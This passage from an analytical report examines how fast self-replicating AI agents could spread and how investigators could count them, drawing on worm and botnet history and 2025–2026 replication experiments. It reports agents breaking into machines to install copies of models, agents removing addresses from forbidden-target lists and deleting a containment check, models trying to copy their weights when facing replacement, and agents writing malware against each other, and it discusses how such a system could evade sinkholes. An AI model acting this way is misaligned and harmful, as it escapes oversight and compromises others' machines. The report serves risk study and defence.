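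The comparison exaggerates the difference, because nearly all the packets a random scanner sends infect nothing. At 4,000 packets a second and seven infections a minute, each Slammer host sent about 34,000 packets, or 14 megabytes, for every new infection. An AI agent needs to send its model only after it has access to a machine. Even so, sending the larger model takes more than 17,000 times as much data as Slammer sent per infection.

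If every copy immediately sends the larger model to one new server at a time, over its own one-gigabit-per-second connection, each transfer takes 33 minutes and the number of copies doubles in that time. The model's size therefore prevents it from spreading as fast as Slammer, but not as fast as Code Red.

A system can also avoid this limit. If its model is available for public download, many new servers can fetch it at the same time, and the speed of the original server's connection doesn't matter. An agent that uses a model through an API needs to copy only the program that directs the model, and that program can be small.

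### Growth limited by GPUs, money and accounts

Almost any vulnerable server could run Code Red or Slammer, but an AI system that rents its hardware can add copies only as fast as it can open accounts and pay for more GPUs.

Limited income alone can keep growth slow. Suppose each server in the hypothetical system earns 10% more than its rent, and the system spends the whole surplus on new servers. After a month, ten servers have earned enough to pay the first month's rent on an eleventh. The system grows by 10% a month and doubles in a little over seven months, so it makes no practical difference whether copying the model takes 30 minutes or five hours.

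Account approval can limit an AI system to linear growth. If hosting companies accept one new account a month and each account can rent one server, the system grows from four servers to eight in four months but needs another eight months to reach sixteen, so the doubling time gets longer as the system grows. Code Red's first version also spread linearly because all its copies worked through the same sequences of addresses, and Staniford and colleagues note that it never infected many machines.

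A shortage of GPUs would slow the spread of an uncontrolled AI system much as a shortage of bandwidth slowed Slammer, because each new copy would leave fewer resources for the next. The same applies to a worm that runs its model on infected machines, if few of those machines are powerful enough.

### A model of additions and losses

The logistic equation also has no term for losses, so it treats every infected host as permanently infected. In practice, restarting a computer removed Code Red until the worm reinfected it. Crawley and Tanaka's population model includes losses and counts active units, so it can describe a system that rents its servers as well as one that steals them.

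In the simplest version, each of *N* units makes its own attempt to add others over a period of length τ. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ units on average. During the same period, the population loses a fraction μ of its units, for example because they run out of computing budget or somebody shuts them down. The expected additions are κqN and the expected losses are μN, so the growth rate is

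(κq − μ) / τ.

The population grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if *q* is smaller. If each unit of the hypothetical system tries once a month to rent one more server (κ = 1) and the system loses 20% of its units a month, it needs a success rate above 20% to grow. At 30%, it would grow 10% a month and double in about seven months. Population size does not affect the threshold, because additions and losses both rise in proportion to the population.

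Size begins to matter when the units work together. In the second version, all *N* units make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A larger group can search for opportunities more thoroughly, so *p* rises with *N*:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) (N / N_ref)^(−β).

Here, p_ref is the success rate of a reference group of N_ref units, and β, the collaboration gain, determines how much a larger group helps. Each doubling of the group multiplies its probability of failure by 2^(−β). A successful attempt adds κN units, so the population again needs a success rate of μ/κ to hold its size. It reaches that rate at a critical population of

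N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10, although growth requires 0.20. With β = 0.035, the critical population is

16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463.

A group of 16 would shrink and a group of 500 would grow, even though the agents in both were equally capable. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on small groups cannot show that a larger group of the same agents would fail to spread.

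The number 463 is illustrative and very sensitive to β. To check whether their formula was consistent with published results, Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's test of exploiting known software flaws. They got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the model used. In the example, the two ends of that range give critical populations of about 1,780 and 88. The fits are weak evidence even for this range, since they use only three group sizes and the test did not involve adding units.

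Whether a population grows also depends on how its members collaborate. Crawley and Tanaka consider a group whose useful work levels off as it gets larger because its members share a bottleneck. In their example, the critical population rises to about 550, and no group of any size grows if β is below about 0.026. If coordination costs eventually make larger groups less productive, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

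This is a toy model, and no field data exist to test it. Crawley and Tanaka present it as a framework for experiments and write that it cannot establish whether current groups of agents are near a threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

For a system that rents its servers, the most doubtful assumption is that a successful attempt adds units in proportion to the existing population. The model holds κ constant, so computing power and accounts never run short. Crawley and Tanaka suggest making κ depend on *N* where resources are scarce. Suppose instead that each success opens one account with room for two servers, whatever the system's size. If the system makes one attempt a month, half of its attempts succeed, and it loses 10% of its servers a month, it gains one server a month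 on average. At ten servers it also loses one a month, so it would tend to stay at about that size instead of continuing to grow.

### Why doubling time is a poor threshold

Comparing additions with losses still makes sense when the details of the model don't apply, because it doesn't require a fixed pool of targets, random scanning or free copies. It also works whether the system steals or rents its servers. Doubling time leaves out much of this information, as shown by three hypothetical systems that each start the month with ten active units.

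| System | Units added | Units lost | Units at end of month | Doubling time if this continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 11 | 7.3 months |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 7.3 months |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | never doubles |

Systems A and B have the same doubling time, but B replaced half of its units in a month and still grew. System C doesn't grow, but it replaces losses that would halve it if it couldn't add units. If defenders caused those losses, B and C have withstood a serious attempt to remove them, while A may never have faced one.

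A question about whether an AI system would double within a day would resolve no for all three. It would resolve yes for a system that went from one unit to two in an afternoon before its developer switched it off the next morning. With numbers this small, a single successful rental can produce a short doubling time. Code Red's doubling time was more informative because it summarised hundreds of thousands of infections, and a fast worm left defenders little time to respond. Speed is still worth asking about for worms that spread within minutes, including those that use AI.

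Additions and losses are harder to measure than a growth curve from a telescope. An investigator needs to identify the system's units at the start and end of a period and know which ones are new. A hosting company can say how many of the system's accounts it closed in a month, but not how many servers the system rented from its competitors. A low loss rate is also hard to interpret unless the investigator knows whether anyone was trying to shut the system down.

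## What controlled replication experiments with AI agents found

In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran laboratory experiments in which they let an AI agent copy itself. In most of them, the agent had instructions to replicate and the researchers had made the targets easy to break into. The researchers owned every machine involved, so they could check each one for a copy, which nobody investigating a real outbreak can do.

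### A week on a 33-host network

The AI worm experiment that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026 is the one most like a conventional outbreak. They built a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and smart devices. Every machine had at least one planted security weakness and could exchange traffic with all the others, and none ran antivirus software or other active defences. The researchers started one agent on a separate machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

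The agent had ready-made tools for packaging and starting a copy of itself, a library of advice on attack techniques and a searchable collection of published vulnerabilities. It had no map of the network and no list of the weaknesses. It used an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. The researchers supplied 30 GPUs, which the 15 runs shared.

The researchers counted a copy only if an independent agent had started on the new host. They checked this by inspecting the machines directly, because the worm could edit its own code and therefore its own logs.

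| Stage reached | Average hosts per run | Share of the 33 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Agent gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Copy started on the host | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 73.8% of the hosts with an identified weakness (23.1 of 31.3 in the table). Guan and colleagues describe this as 73.8% "of the network", but the network had 33 hosts. Their figure for copies, 61.8%, is a share of all 33.

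The success rate per attempt also depends on how it is calculated. The paper gives 44% for break-ins, but its host-by-host list adds up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. Weighting every host equally gives a higher rate than pooling all attempts, because difficult hosts account for many of the failures. The agents broke into the easiest host in all 15 attempts and into the hardest in one of 54. The number of hosts reached therefore depended partly on how long the researchers let the worm keep trying.

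The worm also exploited flaws that became public after its model's training ended. On three hosts with such flaws, it gained full access in 41 of 67 attempts, using public instructions that the researchers had added to its searchable collection. So the number of vulnerable hosts can grow during an outbreak, even if the hosts themselves don't change.

In the main runs, the worm's model ran on the researchers' GPUs, so those runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own model on a stolen GPU. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent administrator logins for five GPU hosts. A copy started in 30 of 32 attempts and had its own working model in 22. Guan and colleagues describe the worm as self-sustaining, but they showed it spreading and setting up its own model in separate experiments. They also note that their results on this network do not establish how the worm would fare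 where vulnerable machines are rare or defenders are watching.

### Three doubling times from one experiment

The runs began with one agent and ended with an average of 21.4, counting the original. That is about 4.4 doublings (log₂ 21.4) in 168 hours, or a doubling time of 38 hours, compared with 8.5 seconds for the Slammer worm.

The doubling time depends on the period chosen. Guan and colleagues write that the worm took about five days to reach half the network. If half the network means 16 or 17 copies, the doubling time was 29 hours over the first five days and about a week over the last two days.

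A single doubling time assumes exponential growth, but the worm's growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed. At a steady 3.3 new copies a day, going from one agent to two takes about seven hours, while going from eight to sixteen takes more than two days. A network of 33 hosts also has room for only about five doublings, and the hosts still uninfected near the end of the week were mostly the difficult ones. The slowdown shows that the worm was running out of easy targets in this network, but not how fast it would spread through a larger one.

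The laboratory's equipment may explain why growth was linear at first. The shared GPUs could handle about ten requests at a time for each run, so once there were several copies, any new ones had to share the same computing power. A worm that captured a GPU with every few hosts might speed up as it spread. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm could also spread more slowly if it started with a single GPU and every copy had to wait for it.

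### Copying the model as well

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a machine and install a complete working copy of its model there. Each run had one target, a web application with a single, simple weakness and no defences. They prompted the agent to break in, obtain login details and install the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

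| Model directing the attack | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
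| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their parameters stay on their developers' servers, so they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another company's model on a machine it has broken into.

Air and colleagues report rates without refusals. That makes sense for open-weight models because attackers can remove their safeguards. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that basically any removal method you can find with a web search works.

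The smaller Qwen model's lead over the larger one is uncertain. The two models used different agent software, and with fewer than 50 runs each, the smaller model's 95% confidence interval of 22% to 47% overlaps the larger model's interval of 10% to 33%.

The researchers also ran a replication chain across four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the 27-billion-parameter model one prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, a copy was running on the fourth machine, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

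The chain grew from one running system to four in 161 minutes, which is two doublings at about 80 minutes each. The similarity to Mirai's early doubling time of 76 minutes is a coincidence, because the researchers had prepared exactly one target for each copy and the chain could add only one system at a time. They give no success rate for complete chains on these machines.

Their other tests suggest that most such chains would break early if each copy had only one attempt. Every stage in those tests started from a saved copy of an earlier success, so the researchers could test later stages even when an attempt at an earlier one failed. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the stages are independent, all three would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. An agent that can retry would do much better, as the Toronto worm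 did.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results might look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. This criticism of the percentages is fair, since they would probably fall against better-defended targets, but it does not affect the finding that a copy made by an agent can make another copy.

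### Eight devices and one capable model

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether AI systems could spread across cheap consumer devices without a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the main test. The researchers emulated eight Android devices on Google's cloud and left a debugging interface open on each, so the agent did not have to defeat any security. The agent had to move from device to device, transfer files and set up an inference server, the software that runs a model and answers requests.

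The agent used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. It set up all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, which ran on a separate server throughout. The agent installed Llama 3.1 8B on them, a model about one-ninetieth the size.

A successful trial would count as eight hosts but only one active unit, unless the installed model could continue the process by itself. It seems unlikely that it could, since no other open-weight model in the tests completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic found GLM-5.2 and stronger models capable of end-to-end replication in its simplified tests. On the emulated devices, this is true of GLM-5.2 only if installing a different, weaker model counts as replication.

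Anthropic also measured how fast a model runs on cheap hardware. Fifteen Android TV boxes working together ran a model with 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens per second. Anthropic estimated that the model would need 71 to 150 hours at that speed to set up an inference server on new hardware, and that a model with 9 billion parameters would need 28 to 51 hours.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 agent-years. A growing number of copies would share that work. If every copy set up another every 28 hours and never failed, 21 doublings would produce two million copies in about 25 days. Neither figure is a forecast, because the small models could not complete the whole process alone.

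Such a fleet would have little computing power for its size. Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model but would have only about as much computing capacity as 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The hypothetical four-server system, with 32 GPUs, would have about 80% of that capacity if its GPUs were H100s.

Anthropic projected that a model with around 30 billion parameters could be capable enough to replicate by the end of 2026. It based this on past improvement in general AI capability, so the projection assumes that replication skill will improve at a similar pace. Canal told Engadget that he would have expected the danger to become serious around the summer of 2027.

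### Replication without an instruction

All of these agents replicated because somebody told them to or gave them a task that required it. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate from propensity, which is whether a system tries to replicate. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who gave language models access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software for starting and stopping copies of programs. More than half of the models tried to replicate themselves under operational pressures.

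This is evidence that an agent may add copies without a direct instruction. It does not show that the agent could reach a machine outside the cluster, because the set-up gave it access to the cluster. Human administrators also start extra copies when a service is overloaded, so an agent that tries to replicate may just be keeping a service running in an ordinary way. Air and colleagues also cite Meinke and colleagues (2024), who found that models sometimes tried to copy their parameters to another server after learning that their developers would replace them.

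Agents can also write self-replicating malware instead of copying themselves. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, with no information about one another, had to convert the same software into different programming languages. When they detected conflicting changes, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours and used it against one another.

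The test ran on a virtual machine, so it is not evidence that the malware can spread across a network. If such malware escaped, the number of infected hosts could grow while the number of AI systems stayed the same. The malware could also keep running after someone switched off the agent that wrote it. Such a case would count toward a question about an "AI-created worm" but should not count toward one about copies of an AI system.

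### Higher scores on separate tasks

Black, Stickland and colleagues created RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, to measure the skills that replication requires. The tasks cover obtaining resources, stealing a model's parameters, setting up a copy on new machines and keeping it running. They tested five leading models and concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, although they succeeded at many components and were improving quickly. According to Air and colleagues, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families.

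The British government's AI Security Institute tested seven models on RepliBench. The models did well at obtaining computing power but had trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. The institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60%.

A system that scores 60% on separate tasks may replicate in far fewer than 60% of attempts. If replication requires one success in each of RepliBench's four areas, and each has an independent 60% chance, the whole sequence will succeed about 13% of the time. UK AISI cautions that even success on every component would not guarantee replication from start to finish.

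Complete sequences are therefore better evidence of a trend. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside expert Casanova-Mazet says the new part of Palisade's results is the change between model generations. Success rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later. Both models faced the same targets, so the targets' weak security cannot explain the rise. This test will soon be too easy to show further improvement, and it may already be too easy for models newer than those in the table.

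### When copies do not look alike

Investigators could tell that thousands of Code Red infections belonged together because the infected hosts behaved alike. Security software often relies on the same kind of similarity when it searches for signatures, which are patterns in code or network traffic that identify known malware.

The Toronto worm attacked different hosts in different ways. One victim might report a stolen password and another an unpatched server, with nothing to suggest a common cause. An investigator who sorted cases by method would count one outbreak as many small incidents. A forecasting question about whether an AI system would infect 1,000 computers could then resolve no because nobody had connected the cases.

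Sorting cases by model can cause the opposite error. All copies of an open-weight model have identical parameter files, including copies that unrelated people download. Two criminals using the same model and agent software could therefore look like a single outbreak.

Downloads also hide which copy created which. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the model from the Hugging Face platform instead of copying it from the machine it was already using. No large file passed between the old and new machines, so a record of file transfers would not connect them.

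The worm's ability to edit its own code could also make infected hosts harder to count. Guan and colleagues observed agents removing addresses from a list of forbidden targets and deleting a check that had stopped some new copies from starting. The outer containment held because it ran on machines the worm could not control. The Torpig researchers could count hosts because every infected computer sent them an identifier calculated in a known way. A system that edits its code could change that identifier or stop sending it.

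Although the worm's copies adapted, they used the same tools, which produced consistent patterns in their network traffic and in how they reused passwords. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out methods of concealment, and they warn that an attacker could direct an agent to vary these patterns too. None of the experiments tested whether investigators could still recognise the copies as one outbreak if these patterns varied.

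### Bailey's objections

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech and a co-author of *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, thinks researchers have overstated how new this is. He told Engadget that Mirai already ran on routers and cameras with different processors, although each new type required human work. In his view, AI will "redistribute" that work and change the economics between attackers and defenders, but it won't do anything new. Guan and colleagues, by contrast, call the worm a fundamentally new threat because it generates an attack for each target, so fixing one flaw does not stop it.

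The two positions are closer than they seem, because Guan and colleagues also expect the main effect to be economic. Attackers could already tailor an attack to one target, but each attack required an expert's time. Bailey may well be right that, in terms of the harm an attacker can do, AI agents are only doing the same work experts did before.

People usually adapt malware before releasing it, so an analyst can collect a version and measure its spread by looking for other hosts that run it. An agent that devises its attack on the spot may leave no version to collect.

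Bailey also objects to calling Anthropic's system self-replicating, because its designs split one model across several devices, whereas a worm puts a complete copy of itself on each host. He expects a real AI botnet to work more like a dropper, a small program that gains access to a device and installs other code. The botnet would put a small coordination tool on each device and send instructions from elsewhere.

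If Bailey is right, infected devices would far outnumber AI systems. His description fits the Anthropic experiment, in which the capable model never moved, but not Palisade's chain, where each machine received the full model, the agent software and the prompt. The Toronto worm falls in between. It started an agent on most of the hosts it took over, but agents on hosts without a GPU relied on a model running elsewhere.

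His last objection is that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its own form and behaviour, as some worms do. Anthropic did not attempt retraining. The closest it came was letting copies pass notes to their successors, which then got better at setting up inference servers. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, similarly argues that a system which copies its parameter file exactly cannot evolve, because its copies do not vary. Both points concern the model itself, but the Toronto agents changed the software around the model without any retraining. That may be enough to make two copies look different to an investigator looking for matching code.

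### Which results investigators could observe in the wild

The experiments produced three main metrics. Each relied on information that the researchers had because they controlled the laboratory.

| Metric | Information it requires | Could investigators measure it in the wild? |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | A record of every failure | Rarely |
| Hosts reached | Access to all affected machines | Partly |
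| Generations completed | Which copy created which | As a minimum |

Success per attempt is the most useful of the three for comparing models, but it requires a count of failures. Many organisations would not notice a failed break-in, and those that did would have little reason to publish it. They would also have trouble telling an AI agent's failed attempt from the many other break-in attempts that reach any server on the internet. A company that provides a model through an API might have better records of attempts made with that model, but nobody has equivalent records for an open-weight model running on a stolen GPU.

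Investigators could partly measure the number of hosts reached if the hosts have owners who let them examine the machines. Guan and colleagues confirmed their count with a program that had login details for every virtual machine. In a real outbreak, investigators would have to extrapolate from the machines they could examine, and adaptive attacks would make it harder to know which ones to check.

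Generations completed is the number of copying steps from the original system to its most distant descendant. A copy made by the original is the first generation, and a copy made by that copy is the second. The Toronto worm averaged 5.1 generations per run and reached seven in two runs. The number of generations is a poor measure of an outbreak's size, because seven generations could consist of only seven copies, and 20 copies made directly by the original would count as one generation.

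The second generation is important because it shows that the copies can reproduce. Hintze applies the same test to tiny language models that write the code and data for training their successors, counting an offspring towards fitness only if it can itself reproduce. In his first lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies of their parent, and every altered one failed to reproduce. A simple count of offspring would have included those failures. His models replicate by training new ones, so his numbers don't apply to agents that copy files, but an AI worm could similarly leave broken installations behind.

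Investigators could establish a minimum number of generations from very few machines, including rented servers. If the system on one server set up a copy on a second, and that copy set up another on a third without human help, there would be at least two generations, even if nobody knew how many other copies existed. To establish this, investigators would need records that the system has not altered, such as a hosting company's logs, and evidence that no person started the later copies.

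All three metrics describe how agents add copies. None of the main experiments included a defender who removed copies, so there is no loss rate to compare with the success rate. In Crawley and Tanaka's population model, a system with no losses grows at any success rate above zero.

The Toronto researchers tried to remove copies in one run, which they excluded from their results. They had accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread rapidly. After 80 hours they stopped all the agents except one, which they had missed. That agent still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

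## Sinkhole visibility: why investigators could see botnets at all

Investigators of botnets can rarely log in to the infected machines, so they get much of their information from sinkholes, which work only if the machines try to reach their operator. The Conficker worm is the best-documented example, partly because its authors kept changing it to evade defenders.

### How Conficker's hosts looked for instructions

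Defenders can easily block a command server with a fixed address, so Conficker, like Torpig, used a list of domain names that changed every day. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, describe the procedure in the first version, Conficker A:

1. The infected host gets the current date from a well-known website.
2. It uses the date to calculate 250 domain names with endings such as .com and .org. Every host calculates the same 250 names on the same day.
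3. It looks up the names. Most of them don't exist, but if one leads to a server, the host sends that server a short web request.
4. If the server returns a program, the host checks it for the authors' digital signature and runs it only if the signature is valid.

The host repeated this every three hours. To reach the whole botnet, the authors needed to register only one of the day's 250 names.

Defenders could do the same calculation. Porras and colleagues at the research institute SRI International recovered it from the worm's code and used it to list the domain names for several months ahead. They registered some of these names and pointed them to a web server, their sinkhole. Any infected host that stayed online for three hours should have contacted it, and the wording of the request showed whether the host had Conficker A or its successor, B. By late January 2009, they had recorded 4.7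 million IP addresses for A and 6.7 million for B. After allowing for changing addresses, they estimated about one million active hosts for A and fewer than three million for B.

Because of the signature check, Porras and colleagues could count the hosts but could not make them run anything, such as a removal tool. Each request also included a tally of how many other computers the host had infected. The security company F-Secure had proposed adding up these tallies to estimate total infections, but the SRI researchers found that this vastly inflated the total. One likely reason is that Conficker could reinfect a computer that already had it, which raised the tally again.

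### Fifty thousand names a day

In January 2009, the company Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker domain names a day, at first with its own money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that others in the effort considered this "fundamentally unsustainable". In February, the registries, the organisations that manage endings such as .org, began blocking the names so that nobody could register them. Within weeks, Conficker's authors responded with a version that SRI calls Conficker C and Microsoft calls D. It generated 50,000 names a day under 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries.

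A .com or .net name cost about $5 to $10 a year at the time. Registering 50,000 new names every day would mean buying 18.25 million a year, which Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated would cost $91.3 million to $182.5 million. Nobody paid that much, because registries could block names without selling them. *Conficker* reports that one registry operator, Afilias, told InternetNews.com it had already blocked over 300,000. Coordination was a bigger problem than money. Piscitello writes that some country registries refused to act without a court order, and even a day's delay mattered because the list changed daily.

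The price of all 50,000 names is the price of cutting off the operator. Counting the hosts is much cheaper. According to Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Conficker C Analysis*, each host picked only 500 of the day's names at random and looked each one up once. If defenders hold *m* of the names, the chance that a given host tries at least one of them is

1 − (1 − m/50,000)^500 ≈ 1 − e^(−m/100).

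By registering 100 domain names a day, defenders would see about 63% of the hosts that finish their daily round. With 500 names a day, they would see about 99%, at a market price of $0.9 million to $1.8 million a year. The real share would be somewhat lower, because a round could take more than four hours and some people would switch their computers off before it finished. Conficker C also ignored servers whose addresses were on a built-in blacklist.

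Conficker's authors could also reach only about 1% of the infected hosts each day through a single domain name that the registries missed. However, Conficker C could pass signed programs directly from one infected host to another, so reaching a small share of hosts might have been enough.

People who worked on Conficker disagree about how well blocking its domain names worked. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that nearly everyone it interviewed thought the effort to stop the malware's authors from controlling the botnet had succeeded. It also found that the authors had upgraded nearly a million computers to Conficker C despite the blocking. *Does the DGA work*, a presentation to DNS-OARC, an association of domain name operators, describes Conficker C as "not possible to contain". This dispute is about containment,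 and missing a few thousand domain names could let the authors back in while making almost no difference to a count of infected computers.

### Botnets without a central server

Some operators did without a command server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected host keeps a list of other infected hosts, its peers, and passes commands and updates to them. Defenders have no central address to seize, but they can join the network because a host has to communicate with peers it knows nothing about. Checking each peer's identity would require a central authority, which the design is meant to avoid.

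*SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of measuring peer-to-peer botnets. A crawler asks a known peer for its peer list, then asks every peer on that list for theirs, and continues until it finds no new peers. A sensor is a planted node that gets itself onto other hosts' peer lists and waits for those hosts to contact it. The researchers ran crawlers in all eleven botnets active in November 2012 and sensors in seven of them. They planted the sensors three weeks early so that enough hosts would have them on their peer lists.

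The table gives the number of IP addresses each method found in 24 hours in four of the botnets.

| Botnet | Crawler, all addresses | Crawler, addresses that answered | Sensor | Sensor divided by all crawled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 | 41 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 | 45 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 | 3.0 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (largest network) | 350,436 | 88,804 | 443,039 | 1.3 |

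A question about whether version 3 of Sality had more than 100,000 members would have resolved no based on a crawler's count and yes based on a sensor's count from the same day.

The crawler found so few Sality hosts because most infected computers sit behind a home or office router that blocks incoming connections. A crawler can't contact them, and Sality hosts don't include them in the peer lists they share. They can still make outgoing connections, so they can contact a sensor. The crawler and sensor counts were much closer for ZeroAccess because its hosts shared their peer lists without filtering them.

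Sensors missed up to 13% of the peers that had answered the crawlers, and they counted addresses rather than computers. Zeus hosts had permanent identifiers, and in one day the sensor recorded 193,495 addresses but only about 140,000 identifiers. Rossow and colleagues also had to remove two other research groups' crawlers from the Zeus data because they looked like infected hosts.

A peer-to-peer botnet can be visible even to someone who hasn't joined it. Conficker C hosts looked for peers by contacting random addresses, and the worm used the address and the week to calculate which port (a numbered channel on the receiving computer) to contact. SRI worked out the formula, and CAIDA, a research centre that runs a network telescope, used it to pick out Conficker C's packets from other traffic. The method had a high false-alarm rate, flagging up to 400,000 apparent hosts per hour before the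 peer-to-peer activity began in earnest in mid-March 2009.

### What made these botnets visible

These cases suggest four conditions for seeing a botnet from the outside.

- **The hosts contact something.** In October 2025, the command domain of the Kimwolf botnet ranked second in Cloudflare's list of the world's most popular domains. QiAnXin XLab reports that it overtook Google a week later. Traffic on that scale is hard to miss.
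- **Defenders can predict or join the meeting point.** They could calculate Conficker's names in advance and get onto Sality's peer lists. Kimwolf's operators made this harder. SecurityWeek reports that after third parties had taken down their domains at least three times, they moved to names recorded on the Ethereum blockchain.
- **Defenders can imitate the protocol well enough.** How well depends on the botnet. A Conficker host identified itself in its first request, before the server had replied. The researchers who took over Torpig had to send valid replies, or its hosts would have moved on to domains that the criminals owned. A Sality sensor had to answer correctly for some time before other hosts would recommend it to their peers.
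- **The hosts stay within reach.** Torpig's operators moved their hosts to new domains after ten days. In late 2008, the security firm FireEye registered the future domains of Srizbi, a spam botnet, but The Rendon Group writes that it could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks. The operators then regained control.

### Applying the conditions to the four-server system

The hypothetical four-server system doesn't need a command server, because each server has its own model and controller. A Conficker host that couldn't reach its authors could keep spreading but couldn't get a new task, whereas each of the four controllers can choose its own next task. The controllers have to use the internet to earn money and pay for the servers, but the hosting company's other customers use it too. If the company looked only at the traffic, it would probably take the system for a small business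 that uses a lot of computing power.

The four controllers might still communicate with one another, which would give defenders a meeting point to look for. Researchers found Conficker's meeting point by studying the worm's code, and they had plenty of copies. SRI's decoy computers recorded more than 13,000 infections between late November and the end of December 2008. A system that rents its servers has no reason to break into a decoy. Investigators would get a copy only if somebody already suspected one of the servers, so they would have to find part of the system before they could use this method to find the rest.

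Imitation may be the easiest condition to meet. If the controllers exchange messages in ordinary language, a defender with the same open-weight model could write convincing ones. But the controllers could require a digital signature, as Conficker did, and then a defender could at best monitor the messages.

Even a working sinkhole would record only four machines, all at hosting companies, and researchers' own machines tend to look the same. Standard data cleaning, such as excluding virtual machines from the Torpig count, could therefore remove the whole system from the data.

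The system could also react to a loss faster than a human operator. Microsoft announced the joint effort against Conficker on 12 February 2009, and SRI dates the spread of Conficker C to 4 March, so its developers took at most about three weeks to respond. An AI controller might notice a lost connection and pick a new meeting point within minutes, but the other controllers would then have to find it. If they follow a rule agreed in advance, anyone with a copy of the system's files may be able to predict the new meeting point, as with Conficker. Without such a rule, they may lose contact altogether. A botnet operator who lost contact would lose the hosts, but the four AI controllers could carry on separately, and defenders would have lost the one connection that linked them.

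No experiment has tested how well an AI system would do this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the Toronto worm, which had no means of concealment, as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. How quickly a system could change its meeting points is therefore speculative. It is much less speculative that a system could operate without a command server, because this requires no skill at hiding, only running the model on the same machine as the agent.

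### AI systems that investigators could still see

An AI worm with a fixed coordination channel would be visible in much the same way as a botnet. The kind of AI botnet Michael Bailey expects is one example, because its devices would have to get their instructions from somewhere, and defenders could look for the source.

The worm built by Guan and colleagues has a weaker version of such a channel, because copies on devices without a GPU rely on infected machines that have one. A defender who gained control of one of those GPU machines could record which devices contacted it, much as a sensor does. The defender would see only those devices, though, because the worm has no central server and installs its model on every suitable GPU host it captures.

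Sinkhole visibility also depends on who released the system. Air and colleagues distinguish worms that people deploy deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. A criminal who deploys a worm usually wants to collect something, such as stolen passwords, or to send new orders, and both require a connection. An agent that nobody controls has no operator to connect to, so sinkholes are more likely to reveal AI systems that still have an operator than the uncontrolled ones this report is about. Conficker is a partial exception, since its hosts kept trying to contact its authors after the authors had abandoned them, but only because the authors had built it to do so.

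When an agent depends on a commercial model API, one company receives every request the agent makes to the model, including the text the model has to work on, and can close the account. A sinkhole shows that a host is infected, but these requests could also show what the agent is trying to do.

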